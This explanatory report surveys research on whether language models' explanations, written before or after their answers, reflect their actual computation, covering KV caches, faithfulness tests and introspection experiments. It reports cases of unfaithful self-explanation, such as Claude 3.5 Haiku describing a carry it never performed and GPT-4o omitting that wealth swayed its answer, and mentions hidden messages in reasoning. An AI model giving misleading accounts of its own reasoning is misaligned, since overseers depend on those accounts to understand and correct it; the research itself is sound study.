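# Explanations written before and after a language model's answer, and what each can reflect of the model's computation

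## What does it mean to explain before or after answering?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. People often ask such a model to explain its answer, and it can write the explanation before the answer (explanation-first generation, or explain-then-predict) or after it (answer-first generation, or predict-then-explain). The most familiar explanation-first format is chain of thought, in which the model writes step-by-step reasoning before its answer.

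An explanation can help produce the answer only if it comes first, because later text cannot influence earlier text. An explanation written afterward may still correctly describe how the model reached the answer. The order determines only whether the explanation could have influenced the answer, though people tend to infer more from it.

### How a model writes one token after another

One example is the question "What is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462?" The answer is 21. A good explanation is Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides the previous divisor by the previous remainder: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0. The last nonzero remainder is the answer.

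Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. From the tokens so far the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

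P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A forward pass is one run of the network through all its layers. In a transformer, the design behind modern language models, each token enters as a vector, and each token position keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer has several attention heads and a feed-forward network, which read the residual stream and add their results back to it, so the state after any layer is the starting vector plus every addition so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a 2026 paper on the sources of model uncertainty, describes the residual stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the newest position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

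The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Attention is the only operation that moves information from one token to another. Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, explain it through three vectors that each layer computes for each token: a query for the information the token needs, a key for what it offers, and a value for the content it contributes. An attention head compares the current token's query with the keys, converts the similarities into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. For position n, with weights w and values v, and leaving aside a final output matrix, that is

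output at n = Σ wₙᵢ vᵢ, summed over all positions i ≤ n

The condition i ≤ n is the causal mask. It gives every later token a weight of zero, so influence runs only from left to right.

Later tokens can't change an earlier token's keys and values, so the software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. The model first processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, which fills the cache. At each step after that, it processes only the newest token, adds that token's keys and values to the cache, and attends to everything there.

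A model can answer the divisor question in either order. For simplicity, this example assumes that each number is one token and that the reply starts without preamble. In the answer-first order, the forward pass at the end of the prompt produces "21". Whatever computation produced it took place in the model's layers as it processed the prompt, with no written remainders to use. The model then writes out the three divisions in later passes, whose input includes both the question and the number the divisions have to reach.

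When the explanation comes first, the pass at the end of the prompt produces "1071", the start of the first division. Once the model has written 147, later passes can read it instead of computing it again. By the time the model reaches its final answer, it has already written 21 as the remainder of the second division, so the last pass may only have to copy it. The last pass may also get 21 from the question in some other way, without using the divisions, and the finished text would look the same.

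### Which text can influence which

Real systems use more than these two arrangements. In the table, q stands for the question, a for the answer, e for the explanation, t for a separate block of thinking, and r for a later request to explain. An arrow means that the arrangement allows the first item to influence the second.

| Arrangement | Order of the text | Possible influences on the answer | Possible influences on the explanation |
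|---|---|---|---|
| Answer then explanation, one reply | q, a, e | q → a | q → e, a → e |
| Explanation then answer, one reply | q, e, a | q → a, e → a | q → e |
| Separate predictor that sees only the explanation | q, e, a | e → a | q → e |
| Explanation requested in a later turn | q, a, r, e | q → a | q → e, a → e, r → e |
| Reasoning model: thinking, then an answer with an explanation | q, t, a, e | q → a, t → a | q → e, t → e, a → e |

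When the answer and the explanation are in the same reply, the request for an explanation is usually part of the prompt, so it can affect the answer even when the explanation comes after it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, gives as one reason to doubt these explanations that asking for one may change the decision it is supposed to describe. A request made in a later turn can't affect the answer, because the answer is already complete.

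The strictest design uses a separate predictor. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, describes the version that grew out of e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with human-written explanations. One model writes an explanation from the input, and another predicts the label from that explanation alone. The first model still sees the input, so it may have a label in its internal states from the start and write text that reveals it.

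If a model reasoned before answering, its explanation in a later turn can draw on that reasoning only if the text is still in the input. This depends partly on software settings that most users never see. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company's models from before GPT-5.6 do not receive reasoning from earlier turns by default, while GPT-5.6 models do. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, thinking from all turns is kept by default for recent models, starting with Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 5.5. Even then, the developer's code has to send the thinking blocks back, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains. If the reasoning is missing, the model has to explain its answer from the question and the visible reply, much as an outside reader would.

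Reasoning models add another text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation page that the divisor question comes from, states that the company's Claude models draw on the thinking block to produce the final answer. But the thinking that a user can read is a summary written by a different model. The interface never returns the raw reasoning, and the model that does the thinking never receives the summary. The hidden reasoning therefore has arrows to both the answer and the summary, but the summary has no arrow to the answer, so editing it would not change the answer.

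### Two factorisations

The two basic orders correspond to two ways of splitting up the probability of an answer and an explanation together. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes them as two sampling procedures, which in the present notation come to:

Answer-first: P(a, e | q) = P(a | q) · P(e | q, a)

Explanation-first: P(a, e | q) = P(e | q) · P(a | q, e)

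Both equations hold for any joint distribution, and neither describes cause and effect. The causal direction comes from the order in which the model samples a and e. In the answer-first order, the model samples a before e exists, whereas in the explanation-first order it samples e first and then computes a from an input that includes the tokens of e. The two prompts can also produce different joint distributions, because the architecture does not force a model to give the same answers in both formats.

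In the explanation-first order, the overall probability of an answer is an average over all the explanations the model might have written. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses an integral for this; as a sum it reads

P(a | q) = Σₑ P(e | q) · P(a | q, e)

Suppose a model writes the divisions correctly 90% of the time. It answers 21 with probability 0.99 when the divisions are correct and 0.05 when they contain an error, so the written steps affect its answer. Its overall chance of answering 21 is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.90. If the model instead answers 21 with probability 0.95 whatever the divisions contain, the explanation has no influence on the answer, even though it came first.

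This suggests a way to test whether earlier text actually affects later text, not just whether it could. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) defines a direct causal relation between two steps of a reasoning text as one where removing the earlier step, while keeping everything else the same, makes the model produce something that is not equivalent to the original later step.

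### Two kinds of faithfulness

Much of the field uses Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's definition of a faithful explanation, which is one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An explanation can be correct, clear and persuasive without being faithful.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, found that researchers were studying two things under the name "faithfulness". An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if its content reflects the process that led to the answer. Causal faithfulness also requires that the answer causally depend on the explanation text.

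An explanation can influence an answer only if the model writes the explanation first. When the answer comes first, deleting the explanation leaves the answer unchanged, because the model had already produced it. The explanation can affect only what follows it, such as a revised answer. The internal states that later shape the explanation may also have shaped the answer, but the text of the explanation still had no effect on that answer.

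An explanation can be faithful whether it comes before or after the answer. Suppose a model is asked for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, answers 21 at once, and then writes out the divisions in Euclid's algorithm. If its layers did something equivalent to those divisions, the explanation is faithful. If they instead matched the prime factors that the two numbers share, 3 and 7, the explanation is mathematically sound but misdescribes how the model got its answer. An explanation written first can be unfaithful in the same way, since the model might write out the divisions and still get its answer from the prime factors.

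Siegel and colleagues tested explanations by inserting a word into the input and measuring how much the answer's probabilities changed. In one example, Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, had to judge whether a sentence about three people in a carriage pulled by four horses supports the statement that the horses are scrawny. It put 75% on "neutral". When the horses were described as "joyous", it put 94% on "contradiction", and its explanation gave their joyousness as the reason. The logic is poor, but the explanation accurately reports what changed the answer, even though the model wrote it after answering. The method measures only a narrow part of faithfulness, because it checks only whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. The results also depended heavily on the task. When this model answered first, the correlation between a word's effect and its mention in the explanation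 was 0.411 on e-SNLI but only 0.083 on a set of common-sense questions, where explanations tended to repeat much of the input whether it mattered or not.

Broader evidence supports this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether a model's explanation helps other models predict its behaviour on altered versions of a question. For the best models, explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions, and the conclusions held for both chain-of-thought traces and explanations addressed to users. But some explanations were badly misleading. On a question about a car and pedestrians, one model's explanation implied an action that the model did not take once the pedestrians' genders were swapped, and Claude Opus 4.5's explanation for the same question was similarly misleading.

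Causal dependence does not guarantee that an explanation is informative either. Siegel and colleagues note that a model could use words differently from people, because the words' meanings drift or because training favours hidden messages. An answer could then depend on every line of the explanation while a human reader learned nothing true from it. They also expect dependence to become harder to ensure as models can solve more tasks without writing any reasoning, which is a good reason to measure dependence and informativeness separately.

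### Written before does not mean decided after

Some writers call an explanation "post-hoc" if it appears after the answer in the text. Others use the word for any explanation produced after the answer is settled inside the model, wherever it appears in the text. This report uses the second, wider meaning, which is more useful. An explanation written after the answer is therefore always post-hoc, and one written before it is post-hoc if the answer was already settled. A post-hoc explanation can still be true, as the carriage example shows. "Post-hoc rationalisation" is a harsher term for an explanation that sounds plausible but misses the real causes.

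Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, worked out what this means for chain of thought. They treat the instruction, the reasoning and the answer as three variables and distinguish four causal structures:

- Causal chain: the instruction shapes the reasoning, and the reasoning alone determines the answer.
- Common cause: the instruction drives both, and the reasoning has no effect on the answer.
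- Full connection: instruction and reasoning both affect the answer.
- Isolation: neither does, and the answer comes from the bare question or from chance.

When a model generates text left to right, its answer can depend on both the question and the reasoning written before it, but on a given task the model may use only some of these dependencies. If the question is a common cause of the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning does not affect the answer, then the reasoning explains an answer the model already holds in latent form, even though the reasoning is written first.

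To find how the instruction, reasoning and answer were causally related, researchers changed either the instruction or the reasoning and held the other fixed. When GPT-3.5 Turbo added six- and nine-digit numbers, it scored 78.2% with its own reasoning and 76.4% after they replaced digits in that reasoning at random. Accuracy fell to 22.8% when they left the reasoning alone and added a hint at a wrong answer to the instruction. In this pattern, the instruction is a common cause of the reasoning and the answer. However, the model would also keep its answer if it noticed a wrong digit and redid the sum. On school word problems, where the text came in the same order, altered reasoning cut the same model's accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, and the misleading hint made no significant difference.

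A reasoning model can reach its answer in the thinking block, before the visible response begins. In Anthropic's example, the summarised thinking works through the three divisions and ends with 21. The visible response then opens with a statement that it will use the Euclidean algorithm. To a reader who saw only the response, the explanation would seem to lead to the answer, but 21 was already in the model's input before the response began.

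The visible steps can still affect the answer. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, added the thinking block as a fourth variable and tested DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, on addition. Random changes to the thinking lowered accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.4%, while random changes to the visible steps, with the thinking intact, lowered it to 27.8%. Because they held the visible steps fixed when they altered the thinking, they measured only the thinking's direct effect on the answer. They did not measure its influence through the visible steps, which may well be most of its influence.

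## What can an explanation written after the answer draw on?

When a model answers first, the forward passes that generate its explanation can use the text so far, including the answer, just as any reader can. They can also use the keys and values stored in the KV cache, which are a partial record of the model's earlier computation. The model could use that record to describe how it reached its answer, but it could also write an equally fluent explanation without it.

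### What later tokens can read

Suppose a 32-layer model is given a yes-or-no question that ends at token 40. The forward pass at that position produces the answer, "Yes", which becomes token 41.

1. Layer 1 computes a key and a value from the vector for token 40, and the software stores both.
2. Layer 2 computes its key and value from the state that layer 1 left. The same happens at every layer up to layer 32, whose key and value come from the state after layer 31.
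3. Layer 32 adds its own results, which gives the final state and the answer probabilities. The software picks "Yes" and discards both.
4. "Yes" enters at position 41 like any other token. At layer 1 it attends to the layer-1 keys and values of earlier positions, at layer 2 to the layer-2 ones, and so on.

| Product of the pass that chose the answer | In the cache? | How a later token can get it |
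|---|---|---|
| States after layers 1 to 31 | Partly, as keys and values | Attention, at the next layer up or higher |
| What layer 32 added | No | Only by computing it again |
| Answer probabilities | No | Only by estimating them from stored states |
| The chosen token | No, but it returns as input | It enters at layer 1 |

The first row says "partly" because a key or value is a projection of the state, which can leave some of it out.

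When a model computes a result at one token, later tokens can use it only at higher layers. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, point out that this limits how long a model can keep updating a running result. In a 32-layer model, for example, later tokens could update a result from layer 20 and pass it on at most twelve times. The result can return to layer 1 only if the model writes it out as tokens.

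The researchers tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images, by asking it to list the letters in certain panels of a picture. After each letter, the model recomputed its place from the letters it had already written. In one test, they copied the internal state at the comma after a first letter into a run that had written nothing, and in 91% of cases the second run skipped ahead to its next panel. Later sentences in a long explanation probably build on earlier ones in a similar way, as well as on the states behind the answer.

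### A close decision and a clear one

Suppose a model answers "Yes" to two questions. On the first, it gives "Yes" a probability of 51% and "No" 49%. On the second, it gives them 99% and 1%. The scores for the two words differ by about 0.04 in the first case (ln(0.51/0.49)) and about 4.6 in the second (ln(0.99/0.01)). The software feeds back the same token both times, so the same vector enters the next pass.

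If a user then asks how close the decision was, the word "Yes" doesn't show the margin. The model has to recover it from cached intermediate states. It can use those from the pass that chose the answer, or it can use those from the question to judge the matter again. If layers 1 to 31 had already built up most of the 4.6-point difference, the cache can hold a strong trace of it. But the trace may appear only in the keys and values of the last few layers, leaving a later token little processing in which to use it. If layer 32 produced most of the difference, a later pass would have to repeat that layer's computation.

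Some models recover part of this information. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has an internal representation of surprise, meaning how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's previous prediction. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, so "Yes" would score 0.67 in the close case and 0.01 in the clear one. When they steered the model's states towards higher surprise, its next predictions became less certain. This effect on its predictions doesn't mean the model can put its surprise into words.

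### Access to earlier work, but no extra information

The text and the model's weights together determine everything in the KV cache. If the software deletes the cache and runs the same text through the model again, it gets the same keys and values, apart from small rounding differences. The cache therefore gives later passes access to earlier computation, but it contains nothing the model couldn't recompute from the text.

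This makes it hard to tell from ordinary output whether a model has used a stored state. When asked whether it meant to say a word, a model could read from its cache what it had been about to say, or it could reread the question and work out what it would have said. Both methods would usually give the same reply, so researchers have to create a mismatch between the cache and the text to tell them apart.

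When software removes a reasoning block before a later turn, the keys and values of the reasoning tokens are removed too. The visible answer's tokens had attended to the reasoning, so the software has to recompute their states from the shortened text. Suppose a model works out a greatest common divisor in its reasoning and then replies "21". After the removal, the states of "21" come only from the question and the visible conversation. The model can calculate the divisor again, but it has no stored trace of whether the removed reasoning used Euclid's algorithm or prime factors.

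### How training shapes what an answer leaves behind

Training changes a model's weights to reduce its loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The gradient shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Because later tokens read earlier keys and values, the loss on a later token also sends a gradient back through attention to the computation at earlier positions. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, split the training signal at position i into two parts. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

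∇ᵢℓᵢ + Σ ∇ᵢℓⱼ, summed over all later positions j > i

Here ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient through the computation at position i. The first term improves the prediction of the next token, and the second improves what position i stores for predicting later tokens. When a text gives an answer and then explains it, the first term for the pass that chooses the answer comes from the loss on the answer token, and most of the second comes from the loss on the explanation. Training can therefore favor storing information during that pass that makes the explanation easier to predict.

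It is less clear how much models prepare for later text. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two hypotheses. Under pre-caching, a model computes features that are irrelevant to the current token because they will help later. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the current token are also the ones that help later, so the model needs no special preparation. The paper tests these hypotheses with "myopic" training, which blocks the second term in the formula. A myopic model can still read earlier states, but training never rewards those states for being useful later.

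The first experiment used a task in which preparing ahead helps. The model received a stream of random numbers, and at some positions it had to output the sum of a sine function over the previous ten. It could do this well by computing each sine as the number arrived, long before the sum was needed. In one version, the loss was 0.003 after ordinary training. After myopic training it was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

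On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier states, which favours breadcrumbs. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size among Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

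Later tests give a mixed picture:

- Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. Simple grammatical features did not need pre-caching. In Google's Gemma 2, the features with the most influence on later tokens, relative to the next one, were less useful for predicting future words, which supports breadcrumbs as the explanation for looking ahead.
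- Monea and colleagues built a transformer that predicts the next token and stores information for later ones in separate streams. It beat the standard design at every size they tried, by about 2 to 3 percentage points on standard tasks. This suggests that the two jobs compete when they share the same states, as they do in an ordinary model.
- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested whether Qwen-3 models choose "a" or "an" to suit a noun they have not yet written, such as "accountant". According to this 2026 paper, only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently.
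- *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly later states depend on computation done before any output. The dependence faded quickly when models generated strings from a grammar, but it lasted on a path-finding task.

Rofin and colleagues identified another way for a feature to appear before it is needed, which they call circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that it learns because it helps at one position can also appear at others where it doesn't.

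Other researchers have trained models directly on answers followed by explanations. *You Only Forward Once* (2025), which trains a model to judge whether inputs meet a list of requirements, adds the two losses together:

L = L(answer) + λ · L(reasons)

The factor λ keeps the much longer reasons from dominating. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) trained small models on labels together with reasoning from a larger model. The small models were more accurate when the reasoning came after the label than when it came before. They did not have to write any reasoning when tested, so the training must have improved how they computed the label. *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) found the same pattern in a small video model trained on 900 examples. Explanations of one or two sentences after the answer greatly improved results, while reasoning before the answer made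 them worse.

These gains could arise in two ways. The explanation's gradients could flow back through attention and change what the answer's pass computes. They could also improve the shared weights through the explanation's own positions, and the answer's pass uses those same weights. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a training method that uses only the loss on the justification, not the loss on the answer, but both routes remain possible. Myopic training on the same data could distinguish between them.

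Better answers also do not make the explanations more faithful. Both distillation studies used synthetic reasoning as training text, and training leads a model to store whatever helps it predict that text. This information may differ from what produced the model's own answer.

### Conclusions stored on later tokens

A model may work out its decision before it finishes reading the prompt. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, looked for where the cache holds the basis of a decision. The paper, from the company Pine AI, uses the result to propose faster caching methods for AI agents.

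In the main test, the prompt contained a rule and a field that the rule depended on. For example, an order could be cancelled only if its status was "pending", so changing the status to "shipped" should change the decision from cancelling to refusing. Li changed the field and then updated only some of the cached states. A score of 0 meant the model still made the old decision, and 1 meant it switched fully to the new one.

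When Li updated only the field's own keys and values, the score was −0.028 on Llama-3.1-8B and close to zero on most other models, but it was 1.0 when Li updated everything after the field. The model had already combined the field with the rule while reading the prompt and stored the result on later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. Li puts the field's own share of the decision at under 1%.

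Those later tokens might have held only a copy of the status. To check, Li kept the field the same and changed one word in the rule, which reversed the correct decision. Copying the later tokens' states from one version to the other carried over the whole decision, with scores between 0.998 and 1.009, while copying the changed word's state carried over almost nothing. When Li gave the model later states containing the wrong conclusion, the model followed that conclusion even though the field in its cache contradicted it.

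The 1% figure does not hold everywhere. Updating only the field gave a score of 0.137 on Mistral-7B. It gave 0.55 on Llama-3.1-70B, in a test where Li computed the cached states of a long memory document separately and inserted them into the conversation. In some models, the exact positions also matter less. In the first models tested, copying the eight most important later positions gave scores of 0.74 to 0.79, while copying eight random ones gave at most 0.035. In a replication on two other model families, copying eight random positions gave 0.48.

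A stored conclusion need not include the steps that led to it. A later token could read "refuse" from the cache without any record of how the model had applied the rule. Li also found that writing more text changes which states a model relies on. On Qwen3-8B, updating only the field did not change a direct answer, but it did change the answer when the model reasoned in writing first, because the reasoning tokens read the field again. The tokens of an explanation written after the answer could also reread the field, so the explanation could cite the order's status correctly even though the decision had come from a conclusion stored elsewhere.

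### Changing the stored states while keeping the text the same

If researchers change a model's stored states but leave the text unchanged, any difference in what the model later writes must come from those states. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. The prompt showed a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey then forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked the model in the next turn whether it had meant to say that. The models usually said it was an accident.

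In another condition, Lindsey added a vector representing "bread" to the model's states before the forced word. The model then often said that it had meant to say "bread". Adding the vector only during the later question, after the reply, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also added vectors for random concepts, to control for the general disturbance that any added vector causes. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, when the vector was added slightly more than halfway through the layers.

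Asvin G. and Lindsey later ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using cached states from real prompts instead of an added vector. They paired open requests, such as thinking of a food, with specific ones, such as describing haggis. The model answered and then judged whether someone else had written the start of its answer.

In one direction, the model answered the open question freely, and the researchers replaced the question's cached states with those from the specific question. In all eight subject areas, the swap made the model wrongly report that its answer had been forced, for at least one timing of the swap. In the other direction, they forced an answer about haggis and then swapped in the states of the request to describe it. Before the swap, the probability of reporting a forced answer was between 0.56 and 0.99 across five subject areas. Afterwards, it was below 0.01 in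 four of them and 0.16 in the fifth. The swap worked even when made after the answer was complete, so the model must have read the question's stored states again when it made its judgement.

This does not prove that the model stored an intention and later looked it up. The cached states of a request to describe haggis also contain the word "haggis", so the model may only have checked whether the answer fitted the question, as a reader of the text could. Lindsey's earlier design is less open to this objection because the sentence stayed the same and Lindsey checked that models could still copy it out correctly. But the added vector might still have made "bread" seem like a natural response to the sentence. Lindsey notes that a model could use anything from the raw input to a late representation of what it was about to say.

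We can learn even less from behaviour alone. Wang (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted replies that went against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences. When asked, the model detected 9% to 35% of them, with no false positives. It could have detected them by comparing the text with what it would normally say, without reading any state from the earlier pass.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, kept the text fixed and changed only the cache. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers. While the model processed the first user message and a fixed reply, they added a vector for one of nine concepts, such as death or programming, to layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, and measured the probability of "yes" as its next word. Because they removed the vector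 before asking, it could affect the answer only through the cached first turn.

With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the researchers added a document explaining how later tokens can read earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. When they asked the model to pick the concept from a list, its internal predictions also contained information about which concept they had injected.

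### Did the model detect the change, or did the change disturb the answer?

Adding a vector to a model's states may make it say "yes" even if it has detected nothing. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* tested this on 14 open models by adding the same concept vectors when asking whether the model detected an injected thought and when asking questions such as whether the Earth is flat. On average, the vectors shifted the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores by nearly the same amount for both kinds of question. The gap between the two shifts averaged 0.013 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16), but ranged from −2.83 to +4.14 across individual models.

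In a second test, the author injected one concept, such as masquerades, and asked the model about another, such as oceans. No model was significantly more likely to say "yes" when asked about the concept that had been injected. The author concludes that an injection mostly makes models less certain, which moves a confident "no" closer to even odds of "yes" and "no". When a model then names the right concept, it is probably because the vector is still active and makes that word more likely.

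The first part of this explanation might apply to the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, but the second part does not apply directly, because they removed the vector before asking. They report that the probability of "yes" on clear factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, but a large change in the scores can barely move a probability that is close to zero. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% corresponds to a change of about 4.4 in the score difference. If a factual question started with a 0.001% chance of "yes", the same change would raise it only to 0.08%.

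However, a simple loss of confidence does not fit all their results. Without the explanatory document, the model started with an even more confident "no", so an injection that only reduced confidence should have moved it further, but the score difference changed by only about 0.4. The information about which concept they had injected is also evidence of a more specific effect than general disturbance.

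The effect still depends heavily on wording. With a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed salient, adding meaningless filler text raised average accuracy across injected and normal trials to 84%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy instead, from 75.2% to 37.9%. The injection also shifted answers to some confusing factual questions by up to 25.8 percentage points.

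Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's objection that recovering a concept shows only that the effect of the injection persists. The model may not recognise the injection as a change to its own state. According to their account of a study by Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel, models could not reliably tell changes to their internal states from matched changes to the input text. The experiment therefore shows that cached states can affect a later report, but not that the model can identify where the information came from.

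### Readable states and the states an explanation uses

A state may be available at later tokens without affecting the explanation written there. The surprise signal in Llama-3.1-70B is an example. Asvin G. and Lindsey split the effect of their cache swap into the part along the surprise and uncertainty signals and the remainder. The part along those signals alone left the model's judgement about forced answers unchanged, while the remainder reproduced the whole effect. The model had a usable record of how unexpected each token was, but it relied on other information when asked whether the answer was its own.

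A signal can also fade before it reaches the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the model's internal states at each layer into word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. With the plain prompt, the model almost always said "no", so its written answer left out information that was present a few layers earlier.

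Probing a model's states for a decision has the same limitation, because other parts of the model may not use what the probe finds. Li found a feature that perfectly separated the two possible conclusions, but changing that feature alone was not enough to change the decision.

To show that an explanation uses a state, researchers have to change the state while keeping the text fixed, and check whether the explanation changes to match. The cache experiments come closest to this, but they mostly test a single yes-or-no judgement. A full explanation makes many claims, and some may depend on stored states while others do not. In Lindsey's experiment, the altered states led the model to say that it meant to write "bread", but it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind, when the real cause was the vector that Lindsey had added.

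## Do explanations written after the answer describe how it was computed?

Explanations written after the answer sometimes don't describe how it was computed, even for a simple sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. It found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum roughly, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

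The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word. After it answered 95, they asked how it got there. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the "95" in this conversation, they found the same features as before. The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine 6 and 9. But the tens digit came from the rough estimate, and no step in the traced paths carries a 1.

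Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learns to add by developing whatever internal circuits make the right number more likely. Because it learns these separately, the method it describes can differ from the one it uses.

The tracing also has limits. The researchers traced the sum through a simpler replacement for the model's feed-forward layers, then checked parts of the result by changing states in the real model. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. But the last-digit path passed a check on a different text, a journal citation where the model had to work out the year of volume 36. When the researchers swapped the "6 plus 9" feature for a "9 plus 9" one, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

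Other models don't seem to add by the school method either. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers.

### Does the explanation name what changed the answer?

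Few answers have been traced in this much detail, so most researchers test explanations indirectly. The word-insertion test that Siegel and colleagues used builds on a simpler one from Pepa Atanasova and colleagues. With a word w inserted into a question x, the explanation e fails if

answer(x + w) ≠ answer(x), and e(x + w) does not mention w

Like the later version, this test checks only whether the explanation mentions the word, so an explanation that repeats the whole question always passes. A model also passes if its answer never changes, so the test has less to detect as models become harder to distract.

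Tests that use misleading hints have the same problem. In a summary of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to reliably ignore such hints, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, changed whole concepts, such as a person's wealth, instead of single words. They had another model rewrite each question with a concept altered or removed, and calculated three quantities:

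- Causal effect of concept C = the average of D(P(answer | altered question) ‖ P(answer | original question)) over the alternative values of C
- Implied effect of C = the average probability that the explanation presents C as an influence
- Faithfulness = the correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

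One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is incompetent. GPT-4o's results were:

| Concept | Causal effect | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

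The plain correlation for these three rows is −0.5. The published figure is −0.34 because the researchers pooled information across questions to reduce noise. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined", with the explanation that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered the model's caution about stereotypes, but its explanations left this out.

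On 30 such questions, GPT-4o scored 0.56, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-3.5 0.75. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.34, 0.30 and 0.50, with wide margins of error. These models reasoned before answering, so the scores don't measure explanations written after the answer, though the method would work for those too.

The explanation of 36 + 59 would probably pass both tests. If someone changes 36 to 37, the answer becomes 96 and the explanation mentions 37. These tests show which parts of the input mattered but not how the model used them, and carrying the 1 depends on the same digits as the two paths inside the model.

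### Do the answer and the explanation depend on the same things?

Another approach compares what influenced the answer with what influenced the explanation. CC-SHAP, by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, uses Shapley values. The value of an input token is its average effect on the output when it joins different subsets of the other tokens. This gives one list of values for the answer, s(a), and another for the explanation, s(e). The score is their cosine similarity:

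CC-SHAP = s(a) · s(e) / (‖s(a)‖ ‖s(e)‖)

A score of 1 means that the tokens had the same relative influence on both.

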